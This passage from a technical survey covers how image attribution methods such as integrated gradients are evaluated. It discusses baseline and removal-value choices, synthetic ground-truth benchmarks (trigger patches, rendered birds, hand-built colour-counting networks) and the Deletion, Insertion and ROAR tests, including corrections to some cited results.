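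The published version, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, replaced the distance with the correlation between map and mask. Correlation ignores a map's overall brightness and contrast, so the map with values of 1 and 0.1 would get a perfect score. The blank map could not be scored, because correlation is undefined for a constant map, so the edge detector was the remaining control. Only Occlusion beat it consistently on ResNet-50 and VGG19, though five other methods, including plain gradients, did somewhat better than it on average. IG was not one of them, so the L1 distance alone does not explain its poor result.

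Attribution methods look better when scored on ranking. *SPADE* (Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) planted similar triggers and measured how often a pixel on the patch ranks above a pixel elsewhere. The average error across ten methods was 8.99 per cent, whereas random maps would average 50 per cent. Pruning the network to the connections that mattered for the image before computing the map reduced the error to 3.45 per cent. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Casper and colleagues, who used different networks and patches. But a method can rank the patch above most of the image and still score worse than a blank map on L1 distance, because small scores on the other 92 per cent of the pixels add up.

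*What Do You See?* (2020) offers a more practical measure. It replaces the pixels that a map identifies as the trigger with those from the original photograph, then checks whether the wrong answer goes away. This avoids arbitrary removal values because the experimenters have the photograph from before they added the patch.

The masks in the trigger-patch study also omit some of the decisive evidence for two of the four patches, each of which works on only one kind of object. A green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, for instance, but the network learned to ignore the star on other objects. The wallet is therefore part of the decisive evidence, and a mask of the star alone penalises a map that credits both. The baseline probably affected the results too. Casper and colleagues used existing implementations from the Captum software library, where IG compares the image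 with an array of zeros unless the user supplies another baseline. Any part of a patch that matched the baseline's colour could not receive credit.

Control maps can also reveal a bad metric. Domeniconi and colleagues tested several metrics with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. This map carries no information about any image. One popular metric, Average Drop, multiplies the photograph by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. Multiplying by 0.5 only darkens the photograph, and on 1,000 ImageNet images the uninformative map scored about as well as real attribution maps. A map of all ones would get a perfect score because it leaves the photograph unchanged.

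### Birds with removable parts

A mask shows where the evidence is but not how much each piece counts. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured this using computer-generated birds. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 at random as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4 per cent of the test images correctly.

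To find out how much the beak matters in a particular image, the experimenters render the same scene without the beak, run both images through the network and record how far the score for the species falls. This drop is the beak's *part-removal importance*. The renderer shows whatever was behind the beak, so the experimenters don't have to choose between black, blur and noise to fill the gap.

A network trained only on complete birds might respond strangely to a bird without a beak, because the image would be out of distribution. The change in score would then reflect both the missing beak and the unfamiliarity of the image. The same problem caused ResNet-50 to predict "crossword puzzle" for photographs covered with black squares. Hesse and colleagues therefore included birds with missing parts in the training set. A bird without a beak can fit several species, so they labelled each incomplete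 bird with every species that has its remaining parts, all with equal probability. The network then learns to treat a missing part as missing information, and a fall in the score reflects what the part contributed.

This solution has the drawback of changing the network under test. A network trained on incomplete birds may rely on the parts differently from one trained only on complete birds, and most image classifiers are of the second kind.

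The parts are also redundant. Since there are only 50 species among 2,592 possible combinations, four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. If the beak is removed, the chance that another species shares all the remaining parts is about 6 per cent, and even for the tail it is about 14 per cent. A network that used all five parts could therefore lose any one of them with little change in its score, as in the capped sum of Shrikumar and colleagues. All five importances would then be close to zero. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing single parts assumes that the model treats each part separately. They also test sets of parts, for example by checking whether the prediction stays the same when only the parts the map marks as important remain.

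They evaluated 24 combinations of network and method. IG had the best average score among the methods that work on all three standard networks they used. Every method was weakest at ranking the parts. The maps tended to highlight the important areas but did not reliably put them in the right order. The ranking of the methods also differed between networks, so a result on a single network is weak evidence of which method is best in general. Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FunnyNodules*, apply a similar approach to medicine, generating images with adjustable attributes to test whether a model reaches a diagnosis for the right reasons.

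### From birds to silhouettes

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the bird framework to silhouettes, showing white birds on a black background. Species that had differed only in colour now looked the same, so the researchers dropped the duplicates, which left 47 species. The dataset has 47,470 images of 256 by 256 pixels, 470 of them for validation. The classifier, a ResNet-50 with new final layers, reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.89. The ground truth describes what this network does, so it remains valid even when the network misclassifies an image.

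The importance of part j is

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j),

where f is the network's output and removing a part means setting its pixels to 0. Every pixel in the part gets the same value. If the output is 0.9 for the whole bird and 0.5 without the tail, for example, every tail pixel has an importance of 0.4.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six methods: plain gradients, IG, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), and RISE, which covers the image with random masks and averages the results. IG and DeepLIFT used a baseline of zeros, and LIME and KernelSHAP set hidden regions to zero. The table gives three scores. Similarity measures the overlap between the map and the ground truth, with 1 for a perfect match. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the map ranks important pixels above randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 for chance. Divergence measures the mismatch between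 the distributions of importance in the map and the ground truth, so lower is better.

| Method | Similarity | AUC | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

No method does well on every score, and the best method differs between scores. LIME comes last on similarity and first on the other two. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background, but then fail to credit the right parts of the bird. Similarity scores also vary widely between images. IG's standard deviation is 0.430, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean, so IG probably scored either very high or very low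 on most images.

Silhouettes should suit a zero baseline unusually well, because black represents missing content and the removed parts have the same value as the baseline. If the zeros were still black after preprocessing, IG could give credit to every pixel of the bird and none of the background, so blindness to the baseline colour can't explain its low scores. That makes an AUC near chance surprising. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this version of the AUC penalises maps that concentrate on the centre of the image. Another possible reason is that some of the bird's pixels had negative attributions, which rank below the background's zeros.

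Images with parts removed may resemble the network's training images less than the researchers intended. When a part such as an eye lies inside the outline of the body, setting its pixels to 0 leaves a black hole, whereas a bird rendered without eyes would have a solid head. For such parts, g_j may partly measure the effect of the hole on the network's output.

In the same study's test on tabular data, the scores depend largely on how removal is defined. Each of three features takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and "removing" a feature means lowering it by one step. Plain gradients scored 0.980 on similarity, while IG with a zero baseline scored 0.642. But the effect of one small step is nearly the definition of a gradient, whereas IG divides up the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for all zeros. The lower score therefore doesn't show that IG's attributions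 were wrong.

### Cost and realism

The constructions differ in how much work they take and how closely they resemble ordinary image classification:

| Construction | Training needed | Main departure from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Reassigned labels | A new network for each alteration and pair of classes | Labels unrelated to the content of the photograph |
| Disconnected grids | None | A rewired network |
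| Letters and boxes | A small network for each rule | Toy images |
| Trigger patches | Brief retraining of an existing network | A conspicuous patch and an arbitrary rule |
| Rendered birds | A network trained on complete and incomplete birds | Invented objects with interchangeable parts |
| Silhouettes | New final layers | No colour or texture |

Trigger patches seem the best option for the effort involved. One network can be used to test many methods on many images, the photographs are real and the evaluation needs no human judges. But Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans particularly strongly, so a method that highlights a smiley-face trigger may still miss a weaker association that the network learned by accident. Rendered birds take more work and look less like photographs, but they are better for measuring how much each part contributes.

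Good results on artificial images may not carry over to real ones. Kim and colleagues treat a method's SMERF scores as a rough upper limit on its performance in more complicated settings, and Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well as on their artificial birds. A poor result is more informative, provided that the mask and the baseline are based on the same comparison.

Choosing between baselines also requires images that don't favour one of them. SMERF's standard images and the silhouettes have black backgrounds, which suit a black baseline and would hide its main weakness. Relabelled photographs and trigger patches are better because the decisive evidence can be any colour, including the baseline's.

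## Testing a baseline where the right answer is known

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that used only part of the evidence planted for it. They trained the network on two images. The first showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the second showed a circle in the centre and another round shape at the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. They then tested it on each shape separately. It got both edge shapes right but only one of the two centre shapes, which is no better than guessing. The network had learned to ignore the centre shapes, so scoring maps against a mask of all four shapes would have penalised a map that correctly left out the centre.

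The training set had only two images, and an ordinary reliance check revealed the problem. But a check on whole shapes doesn't show which pixels the network relies on. To know the right answer for every pixel, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it.

### A network that counts colours

The network must name the most common colour in an image, ignoring the background. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels, with an almost black grey background (20, 20, 20) and four patches, each a triangle, square or circle in its own colour. Every pixel inside a patch has a 50 per cent chance of staying the background colour, so the patches are speckled.

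The first layers detect colours. A few ReLU units are enough to test whether a whole number x is greater than i:

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)).

For x = 7 and i = 4, this gives 3 − 2 = 1. For any x up to 4, it gives 0. The difference between two such tests shows whether x is exactly N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x)).

A detector for the colour (R, G, B) applies this test to each channel of a pixel:

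C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2).

It returns 1 if all three channels match and 0 otherwise.

The next layers count the detections. In the simplest version, every weight is 1. Training rarely produces such uniform weights, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version with varied weights, chosen so that each pixel still adds exactly 1 to the total. The last layers pass on the four counts, and a softmax converts them to probabilities. One of the networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as ResNet-8, a small conventional network.

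This design determines the ground-truth mask. Pixels of the winning colour count for the predicted class, so they get +1. Pixels of the other three colours count against it and get −1, and background pixels get 0. These values are right for the counts but only approximate for the probability. The mask gives all three losing colours −1, although in a softmax the runner-up affects the winner's probability more than the last-place colour does.

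The network also behaves erratically on out-of-distribution inputs, as trained networks do. Extra channels switch on at any pixel whose colour is neither the background nor one of the four targets, and random connections feed these channels into the counter. A single such pixel can therefore change the counts unpredictably.

### Precision, recall and F1

An attribution map contains continuous scores, so Zhang and colleagues use soft versions of the usual measures. With a_j for the attribution of pixel j and g_j for its value in the mask,

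precision = Σ|a_j g_j| / Σ|a_j|

recall = Σ|a_j g_j| / Σ|g_j|.

Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall measures how fully the map credits those pixels. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are.

Suppose four pixels are relevant, and an attribution map gives them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It also gives 0.5 to each of two irrelevant pixels. The total attribution is 3, of which 2 is on the relevant pixels. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is about 0.57.

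Before scoring a map, Zhang and colleagues divide its positive values by the largest one and its negative values by the absolute value of the most negative one, so one extreme pixel can shrink all the others of the same sign and lower recall. They score each map three times: its positive part against the positive pixels of the mask, its negative part against the negative pixels, and the whole map against all coloured pixels regardless of sign. Because the patches are speckled, a map that fills whole patches evenly gets an overall precision of only about one half.

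### Black against the true background

At a threshold of 0.5, IG passes the test when its baseline is the true background, (20, 20, 20), and fails when its baseline is the usual black, (0, 0, 0), though a viewer could hardly tell the two apart. With the black baseline, IG gave background pixels random positive and negative attributions. Zhang and colleagues plot the scores without printing exact values, but describe the gain in precision as significant.

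IG can credit a background pixel when the baseline is black, because the pixel differs from black by 20 in each channel, but not when the baseline is the true background, where the difference is 0. For the pixel to get credit, the output must also change along the path. The blends between black and the background contain fractional colour values, for which a detector's response rises in a straight line over the last unit of distance from its colour. A background pixel starts 60 units from its final colour, counting all three channels. For the first 59/60 of the path, the network treats it as unfamiliar. In the last 1/60, the network detects the background colour, the extra channels switch off and the output changes, and IG credits the pixel with that change.

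A black baseline would do little harm in the same network without the extra channels. The network would count neither black nor the background colour, so a background pixel's gradient would be 0 along the whole path.

The baseline colour has a similar effect on Occlusion, which here covers windows of 5 by 5 pixels with that colour. A black window introduces an unfamiliar colour even where it covers only background, while a window of (20, 20, 20) changes nothing there. Using the true background colour as the baseline clearly improved Occlusion's precision, but the scores were still mediocre. Window size matters too, because a window that covers one coloured pixel also covers its neighbours.

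A poor baseline affects different methods in different ways. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, also used a baseline of zeros. It located the coloured pixels well but often gave them the wrong sign.

An image containing only the true background gives each colour a probability of 25 per cent. This is the neutral prediction here, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score.

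Black is a good baseline when it is the true background. Zhang and colleagues built another network that counts the white pixels on a black background, divides the count by 30, and returns the remainder. For this network, IG with a black (all-zero) baseline reached the best possible precision and recall on nearly all images.

### Checking the usual tests against the known answer

Because the correct answer was known, Zhang and colleagues could also check the tests that researchers use when it is unknown. Besides the insertion and deletion tests, they checked *Sensitivity-N*, which repeatedly removes N random pixels and measures how well the changes in output correlate with the total attribution of the removed pixels. They replaced removed pixels with black, which is an unusual input colour for the colour-counting network.

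They ranked eight attribution methods by each test and by F1 against the mask, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The reported correlations don't match the ranks printed in the paper's appendix, so the table also gives the correlations calculated from those ranks.

| Reaction to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
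|---|---|---|---|
| With, as reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Without, as reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| With, recalculated | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Without, recalculated | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

In both versions, all three tests agree better with the known answer when unfamiliar colours don't disturb the network. That supports the main claim, that a test's result can reflect the effect of a strange removal value rather than the effect of removing evidence. The size of the improvement is much less certain. With eight methods, a correlation below about 0.74 could easily be due to chance. The two conditions also use different masks, only the positive pixels in one and all coloured pixels in the other. The main text describes the second network as free of the disturbance, but an appendix describes it as still susceptible.

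For the network that counts white pixels, where the removal value matched the true background, the correlations were 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. The adapted tests made such high correlations almost inevitable, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. Because the output is a remainder, Zhang and colleagues changed one pixel at a time and counted a success whenever the output changed. The output changes exactly when the pixel is white, so the tests in effect counted pixels in the mask.

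### The correct answer also depends on a background

One objection to the baseline test is that it is circular. The mask gives background pixels a value of 0 because adding them to the background changes nothing. IG with that background as its baseline necessarily gives them 0 too. Every pixel that can receive credit is therefore in the overall mask, so overall precision is perfect for any network whose map isn't blank, even one with random weights. Only recall and the signed scores can show whether the map reflects the particular network being tested.

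The map made with a black baseline also describes the network accurately. Changing a pixel from black to (20, 20, 20) does affect the output, because it switches off the extra channels. IG with a black baseline correctly divides up the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a black frame. But the output for a black frame is arbitrary, so explaining that difference isn't useful.

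The objection is therefore right about precision, but the test still has value. The network was built to recognise the background colour and count it towards no class, whereas black disturbs the counts, so the background was not an arbitrary choice made for the mask. The experiment shows that a network can respond strongly to a difference that a person can barely see, and that this can spoil an attribution map.

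Even when people agree on the background, more than one answer can be correct. Suppose the network that returns remainders receives an image with 90 white pixels. Its output is 0, the same as for a blank frame, so IG's attributions must add up to 0. The white pixels are interchangeable, so each gets 0. But the mask marks all 90 as relevant, because removing any one would change the output to 29. Both answers are correct, because IG accounts for the difference in output between the image and the blank frame, while the mask shows the effect of removing a single pixel.

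Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, make the reference explicit. Their benchmark consists of small tests, most of them pairing a hand-built network with artificial tabular data. They usually define the correct attribution of a feature as

M(x) − M(x with the feature set to its baseline value),

where M is the model. The baseline value is 0 unless they specify another, on the grounds that people typically consider zero neutral. In their networks for "and" and "or", the inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false, so 0 is not a valid input. There, the reference is the set of opposite values that reverses the output. If ten inputs are all true, "and" returns 1, and reversing them all returns −1. The difference of 2 gives each input 0.2. For logical formulas in general, Lee and colleagues found it too difficult to define a reference and provide no correct attributions.

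One of their tests shows that a benchmark can miss a method's failure when both use the same baseline. It uses features for which a value of zero carries meaning, such as a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues write that a method should ideally give such a feature a non-zero attribution. But by their formula, setting a heart rate of 0 to the baseline value of 0 changes nothing, so the "correct" attribution is 0. IG with a zero baseline also gives 0, and its error on the test was 0.000.

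Another test shows that the order of removal can matter as much as the baseline. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output unless a second feature cancels it, and both are present. The output is 0, the same as when both are absent. Lee and colleagues remove the cancelling feature first, which raises the output to 1, so the correct attributions are −1 for the cancelling feature and +1 for the other. IG assigns 0 to both and has a mean squared error of 0.175. Removing the features in the opposite order never changes the output, so IG's answer would be correct. Shapley values average over the two orders, giving −0.5 and +0.5, and a method that estimates them by sampling has an error of 0.055. Lee and colleagues correctly attribute IG's result to vanishing gradients, but the size of the error also depends on the order they chose.

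IG also does well when both the images and the definition of the correct attribution suit a black baseline. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a convolutional network by hand to recognise small patterns, with zeros where a pattern is absent. IG scored best of 14 methods on most measures, with an F1 of 0.85 against 0.76 for gradient times input. No single baseline matches their definition everywhere, because the correct attribution includes the pixel's value (its difference from black) for patterns that support the class, but 1 minus that value (its difference from white) for patterns that count against it.

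Brandt and colleagues note that darkening the image, as IG does, suits classes that require a pattern to be present but not classes that require one to be absent. None of the methods fully explained an image that belonged to its class because a pattern was missing. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) extended the approach to vision transformers in *BEAM* and again found that attribution methods failed to explain class membership that depended on a pattern's absence.

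### A reference from the laws of a physical system

For a physical system with known equations, a correct answer can come from outside the network altogether. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* does this for Lorenz-63, whose three variables follow the equations

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The researchers trained a network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They also calculated from the equations how a small change in each variable affects the future state. They then substituted these derivatives for the network's gradients in the formulas of three kinds of attribution method to get reference attributions. The reference for plain gradients was the derivative alone, for gradient times input it was the derivative multiplied by the current state, and for IG it was the derivative summed along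 a path from the average state.

Each kind of method agreed best with its own reference. For gradient times input, IG and related methods, the sign was right in 90 to 100 per cent of cases against the matching reference, and in 65 to 76 per cent when the researchers swapped the references of these two groups. The correlation between the sizes of the attributions fell from 0.86–0.99 to 0.19–0.33, excluding one variant that discards negative evidence. A researcher who used only one of the references would have rejected methods that agreed well with their own reference.

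None of these references uses the network, so they avoid one kind of circularity. But the reference for IG still depends on the choice of baseline. The researchers accept this, writing that no single true explanation exists.

The references also describe the physics rather than the network, so an attribution can disagree with them either because the method misrepresents the network or because the network has learned the wrong relationships. Agreement was worst in the calm regions of the system, where the forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without learning the right sensitivities. A network with hand-set weights avoids this ambiguity because its designer knows what it computes.

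### What a pass or a failure proves

Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful for a class of networks only if its score reaches a chosen threshold on every network in the class. Passing on any number of networks can't prove that a method is faithful, because it could still fail on another, and one failure is enough to disprove the claim. A pass on the colour-counting network shows only that IG can recover the right pixels when the user knows the background, so IG may still fail on a photograph.

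The baseline comparison is more informative than a single failure because the network, the images and the method stay the same, so the failure with black must come from the baseline. Hand-built tests can isolate software faults in the same way. Lee and colleagues found that the Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a network where the correct answer was simple. The error fell to 0 when they explained the raw class scores and applied the normalisation step that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend.

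It is harder to say how often trained networks would fail in the same way, because these colour detectors are unusually abrupt and trained networks probably respond more gradually. An orange pixel of (255, 127, 0), for example, is 362 units from the background, and its detector responds only in the last 1/362 of the path. With 50 evenly spaced steps, IG samples that segment only once, at the image itself, so part of its error on such a network may come from using too few steps. Lee and colleagues also caution that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

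### Why photographs have no single true background

In the artificial images, one colour had the properties a baseline needs. It was part of the training data, did not count towards any class and appeared wherever a coloured pixel was missing. In photographs, a baseline can have some of these properties without the others. An all-black image is unlike the training data of most networks, training photographs contain objects of their own, and the water behind a killer whale may help the network classify the whale.

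The baseline can also change what the attributions explain, even for the same input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a network by Mamalakis and colleagues that estimates the average global temperature from a map of temperatures. Three physically reasonable baselines give different attributions for the 2022 map. With a baseline of zero, the attributions explain why the estimate is 15.4°C and not 0°C, and they cover much of the tropics and subtropics. With the average for 1850–1880, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlight land and mid-latitude oceans. With the projected map for 2025, they explain a difference of only 0.3°C and are faint everywhere.

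Zhang and colleagues also tried different baselines on ImageNet photographs, and the maps highlighted different foreground objects. They had no mask to show which map was right. They suggest looking for an accurate baseline for each image separately, perhaps with a generative model. In a photograph of a whale, such a model could replace the whale with plausible water, and IG would explain why the network classified the image as a whale rather than empty sea. But the water around the whale would be the same in both images, so it would receive zero attribution even if the network relied on it.

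## How the removal value changes scores for attribution methods

An ordinary photograph has no ground-truth mask, so researchers usually test an attribution map by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how much the network's prediction gets worse. The removed pixels must be replaced with some other value, and the choice of this removal value can determine which attribution method scores best.

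### Deletion and Insertion

The two standard versions of the test come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which used them to avoid scoring maps against human annotations. Such scoring penalises a map for highlighting background that the network used.

*Deletion* replaces the photograph's pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and *Insertion* adds them to a blank or blurred image in the same order. The score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability, so lower is better for Deletion and higher is better for Insertion. For example, if the probability under Deletion starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each further quarter of the pixels is replaced, the area is about 0.21. With a worse map, the probability might fall to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, for an area of about 0.51.

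Petsiuk and colleagues used a different removal value for each test. For Deletion they chose a constant colour over blur, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For Insertion they started from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because an oval group of pixels restored on a plain canvas might look like a balloon, and blur makes such false evidence less likely. These reasons are sensible, but they don't show that other removal values would rank the methods in the same order.

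Papers still use different removal values. *Saliency-R1* (2026) restores pixels onto a blank canvas, while *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses noise computed separately for each image to keep the altered image as close as possible to the training data. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method to do well on Deletion and Insertion, so the removal value can affect the maps as well as their scores. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues argue that inconsistent choices of this kind partly explain conflicting findings in the field.

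### Eleven removal values

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They computed about 14,000 attribution maps for a ResNet50 and 6,000 for a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, and scored the same maps with different removal values. They used 11 on the ResNet50:

- a single colour: zero, the dataset's mean or median, or a random colour;
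- uniform or Gaussian noise;
- material from the same photograph: its average colour, or its pixels shuffled locally or across the whole image;
- a version of the photograph with either the strength or the position of its wave components scrambled.

On both networks, one of which was a vision transformer, the Deletion ranking of the attribution methods depended heavily on the removal value. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look good by choosing a removal value that suits it.

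Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet50 and somewhat less steady on the vision transformer. Picard and colleagues don't count this in Insertion's favour. They measured how far each partly filled image was from the training data by comparing its internal features in the network with those of the nearest training image. About 80 per cent of the Insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas about 80 per cent of the Deletion score came from images close to the training data. Their explanation is that Insertion starts from an image unlike anything in the training data, so the map that brings the input back to something familiar in the fewest steps scores best. That map may be much the same for every removal value.

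Part of this contrast comes from how the areas build up. With a good map, the Deletion curve drops quickly, so most of its area comes from the first few steps, when the photograph is almost intact. The Insertion curve rises quickly and stays high, so its area comes from nearly the whole run, including many steps at which much of the photograph is still missing. The figure for Deletion is less reassuring than it seems, because all maps get similar scores while the photograph is almost intact. The steps that separate good maps from bad ones therefore probably involve less familiar images.

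Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score, which gives the same quantity as Kim and colleagues' DiffID, as a more stable measure. When Picard and colleagues calculated this difference for 12 attribution methods and ten removal values, the ranking of the methods still changed with the removal value. They suspect that the earlier tests included no removal values that strip out much information.

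Even if every study used the same removal value, the ranking of attribution methods would still vary between networks. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks with fixed settings and checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between networks was only 0.35, and the removal value can't explain this because the test removes nothing.

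### Disagreement in a linear model

Scores can depend on the removal value even in a linear model, such as f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂. At the input (1, 4), the output is 7. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first, but the contributions (weight times input) are 3 and 4, which rank x₂ first.

Picard and colleagues define the Deletion score of a linear model as the sum of the outputs after each removal, and lower is better. They state two propositions:

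- If the test replaces features with zero, the best rankings are those by contribution. Gradient times input, Occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline all rank features this way on a linear model.
- If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the best rankings are those by weight, which plain gradients and SmoothGrad give.

The proposition about zeros is correct. Removing x₂ first gives outputs of 3 and then 0, for a score of 3. Removing x₁ first gives 4 and then 0, for a score of 4.

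The proposition about noise has a sign error. The noise averages +0.5, so it *raises* the output, by 1.5 on average for x₁ and by 0.5 for x₂. The gradient correctly identifies the larger change, but since lower scores are better, the best order puts the smaller increase first:

| What the test does to a feature | Score, x₁ first | Score, x₂ first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | x₂ first |
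| Adds noise averaging 0.5 | 8.5 + 9 = 17.5 | 7.5 + 9 = 16.5 | x₂ first |
| Subtracts noise averaging 0.5 | 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 | 6.5 + 5 = 11.5 | x₁ first |

The proposition becomes true if the test measures the size of the change, or if the noise lowers the features instead of raising them, as in the last row. Either correction preserves the main conclusion that the removal value decides which ranking is best. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments on image networks, because those experiments replaced pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them.

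Replacement in general has a simple formula. Replacing x_i with the value r_i lowers the output of a linear model by

w_i(x_i − r_i),

which is exactly what IG attributes to x_i when its baseline is r. On a linear model, then, the best possible Deletion score always goes to IG with a baseline equal to the removal value. In the example, replacing features with 0 lowers the output by 3 and 4. Replacing them with −2, which is roughly where black ends up after standard ImageNet preprocessing, lowers it by 9 and 6, and the order flips.

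This makes Deletion a poor way to choose a baseline. On a linear model, it can only confirm the baseline the experimenter already chose as the removal value. Deep networks don't follow the formula exactly, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that blurred baselines perform well on tests that delete by blurring, which looks like the same effect.

### Removing information without confusing the network

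A good removal value should remove the information in a pixel and leave an image that the network can still process normally. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores shrank, and the resulting image's familiarity by its distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing removal values did well on both. Those that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data.

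A simple way to check a removal value is to fill the whole image with it, since the network's prediction should then not favor any class. Picard and colleagues tried this with eight removal values, and the ResNet50 still gave a confident prediction for most of them.

An alternative is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. The result looks like a real photograph, so the network should handle it normally. Picard and colleagues object, using Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If a map correctly highlights the snow, Deletion removes it, but the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene. The classifier's score hardly changes, so the correct map gets a poor Deletion score. If a map wrongly highlights the dog, the inpainting model may replace the dog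 with snow, which adds to the evidence the classifier relies on.

They also show that a generative model reconstructed much the same picture from two quite different masks, one scattered at random and one more structured, so the Deletion test would give both masks similar scores. The objection seems right for any fill that depends on the rest of the photograph, because what remains often contains clues that let a generative model restore the evidence a network uses. Inpainting works better when the network relies only on the object, but the test was supposed to find out whether it does.

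Picard and colleagues therefore propose a removal image that depends on the network but not on the photograph. They search for an image x* that brings the features entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible:

x* = argmin ‖h(x)‖²,

where h(x) is the list of those features. If they are all zero, the class scores come only from the last layer's fixed biases. To keep the image from turning into meaningless noise, the search fixes the strength of each wave component at its average over the dataset and adjusts only the positions of the waves. The images for nine networks looked very different from one another, which supports the idea that no single picture is empty for every network.

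The new image balanced information removal and familiarity better than the existing removal values did. This result is encouraging but not surprising, because zero features nearly guarantee small class scores and also limit the distance to the nearest training image. Neither measure shows that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are correct. Checking that would require using the image in a test where the answer is already known.

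The features are near zero when x* fills the whole frame, but Deletion pastes pieces of x* into a photograph, and a network can respond to the seams or to the mixture. The search for x* may also stop at an image that isn't the best available, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.

### Retraining after removal

Another approach is to make the network familiar with the removal value. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which works as follows:

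1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better attribution method.

A strong argument for retraining comes from removing pixels at random. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90 per cent of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to name the object was still there, but the original network couldn't use it. A steep Deletion curve can therefore be mostly a result of the network never having seen such images.

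In a test on artificial data, Hooker and colleagues created 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, IG with a black baseline and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

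ROAR can give a correct attribution map a poor score, which is a reason to question this result for IG. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that uses only one of two strongly correlated features. A correct map credits only that feature. After that feature is removed, a retrained model learns to use the other one, so accuracy barely changes and the correct map scores poorly. The same would probably happen with the digits that have a label-coded corner patch.

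Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest watching for a sudden drop once every copy of the redundant information is gone. This helps if the map ranks all the copies highly, but a correct map of a model that ignores one copy need not rank that copy highly. ROAR is better suited to finding which pixels carry information about the label than to finding which pixels a particular network used.

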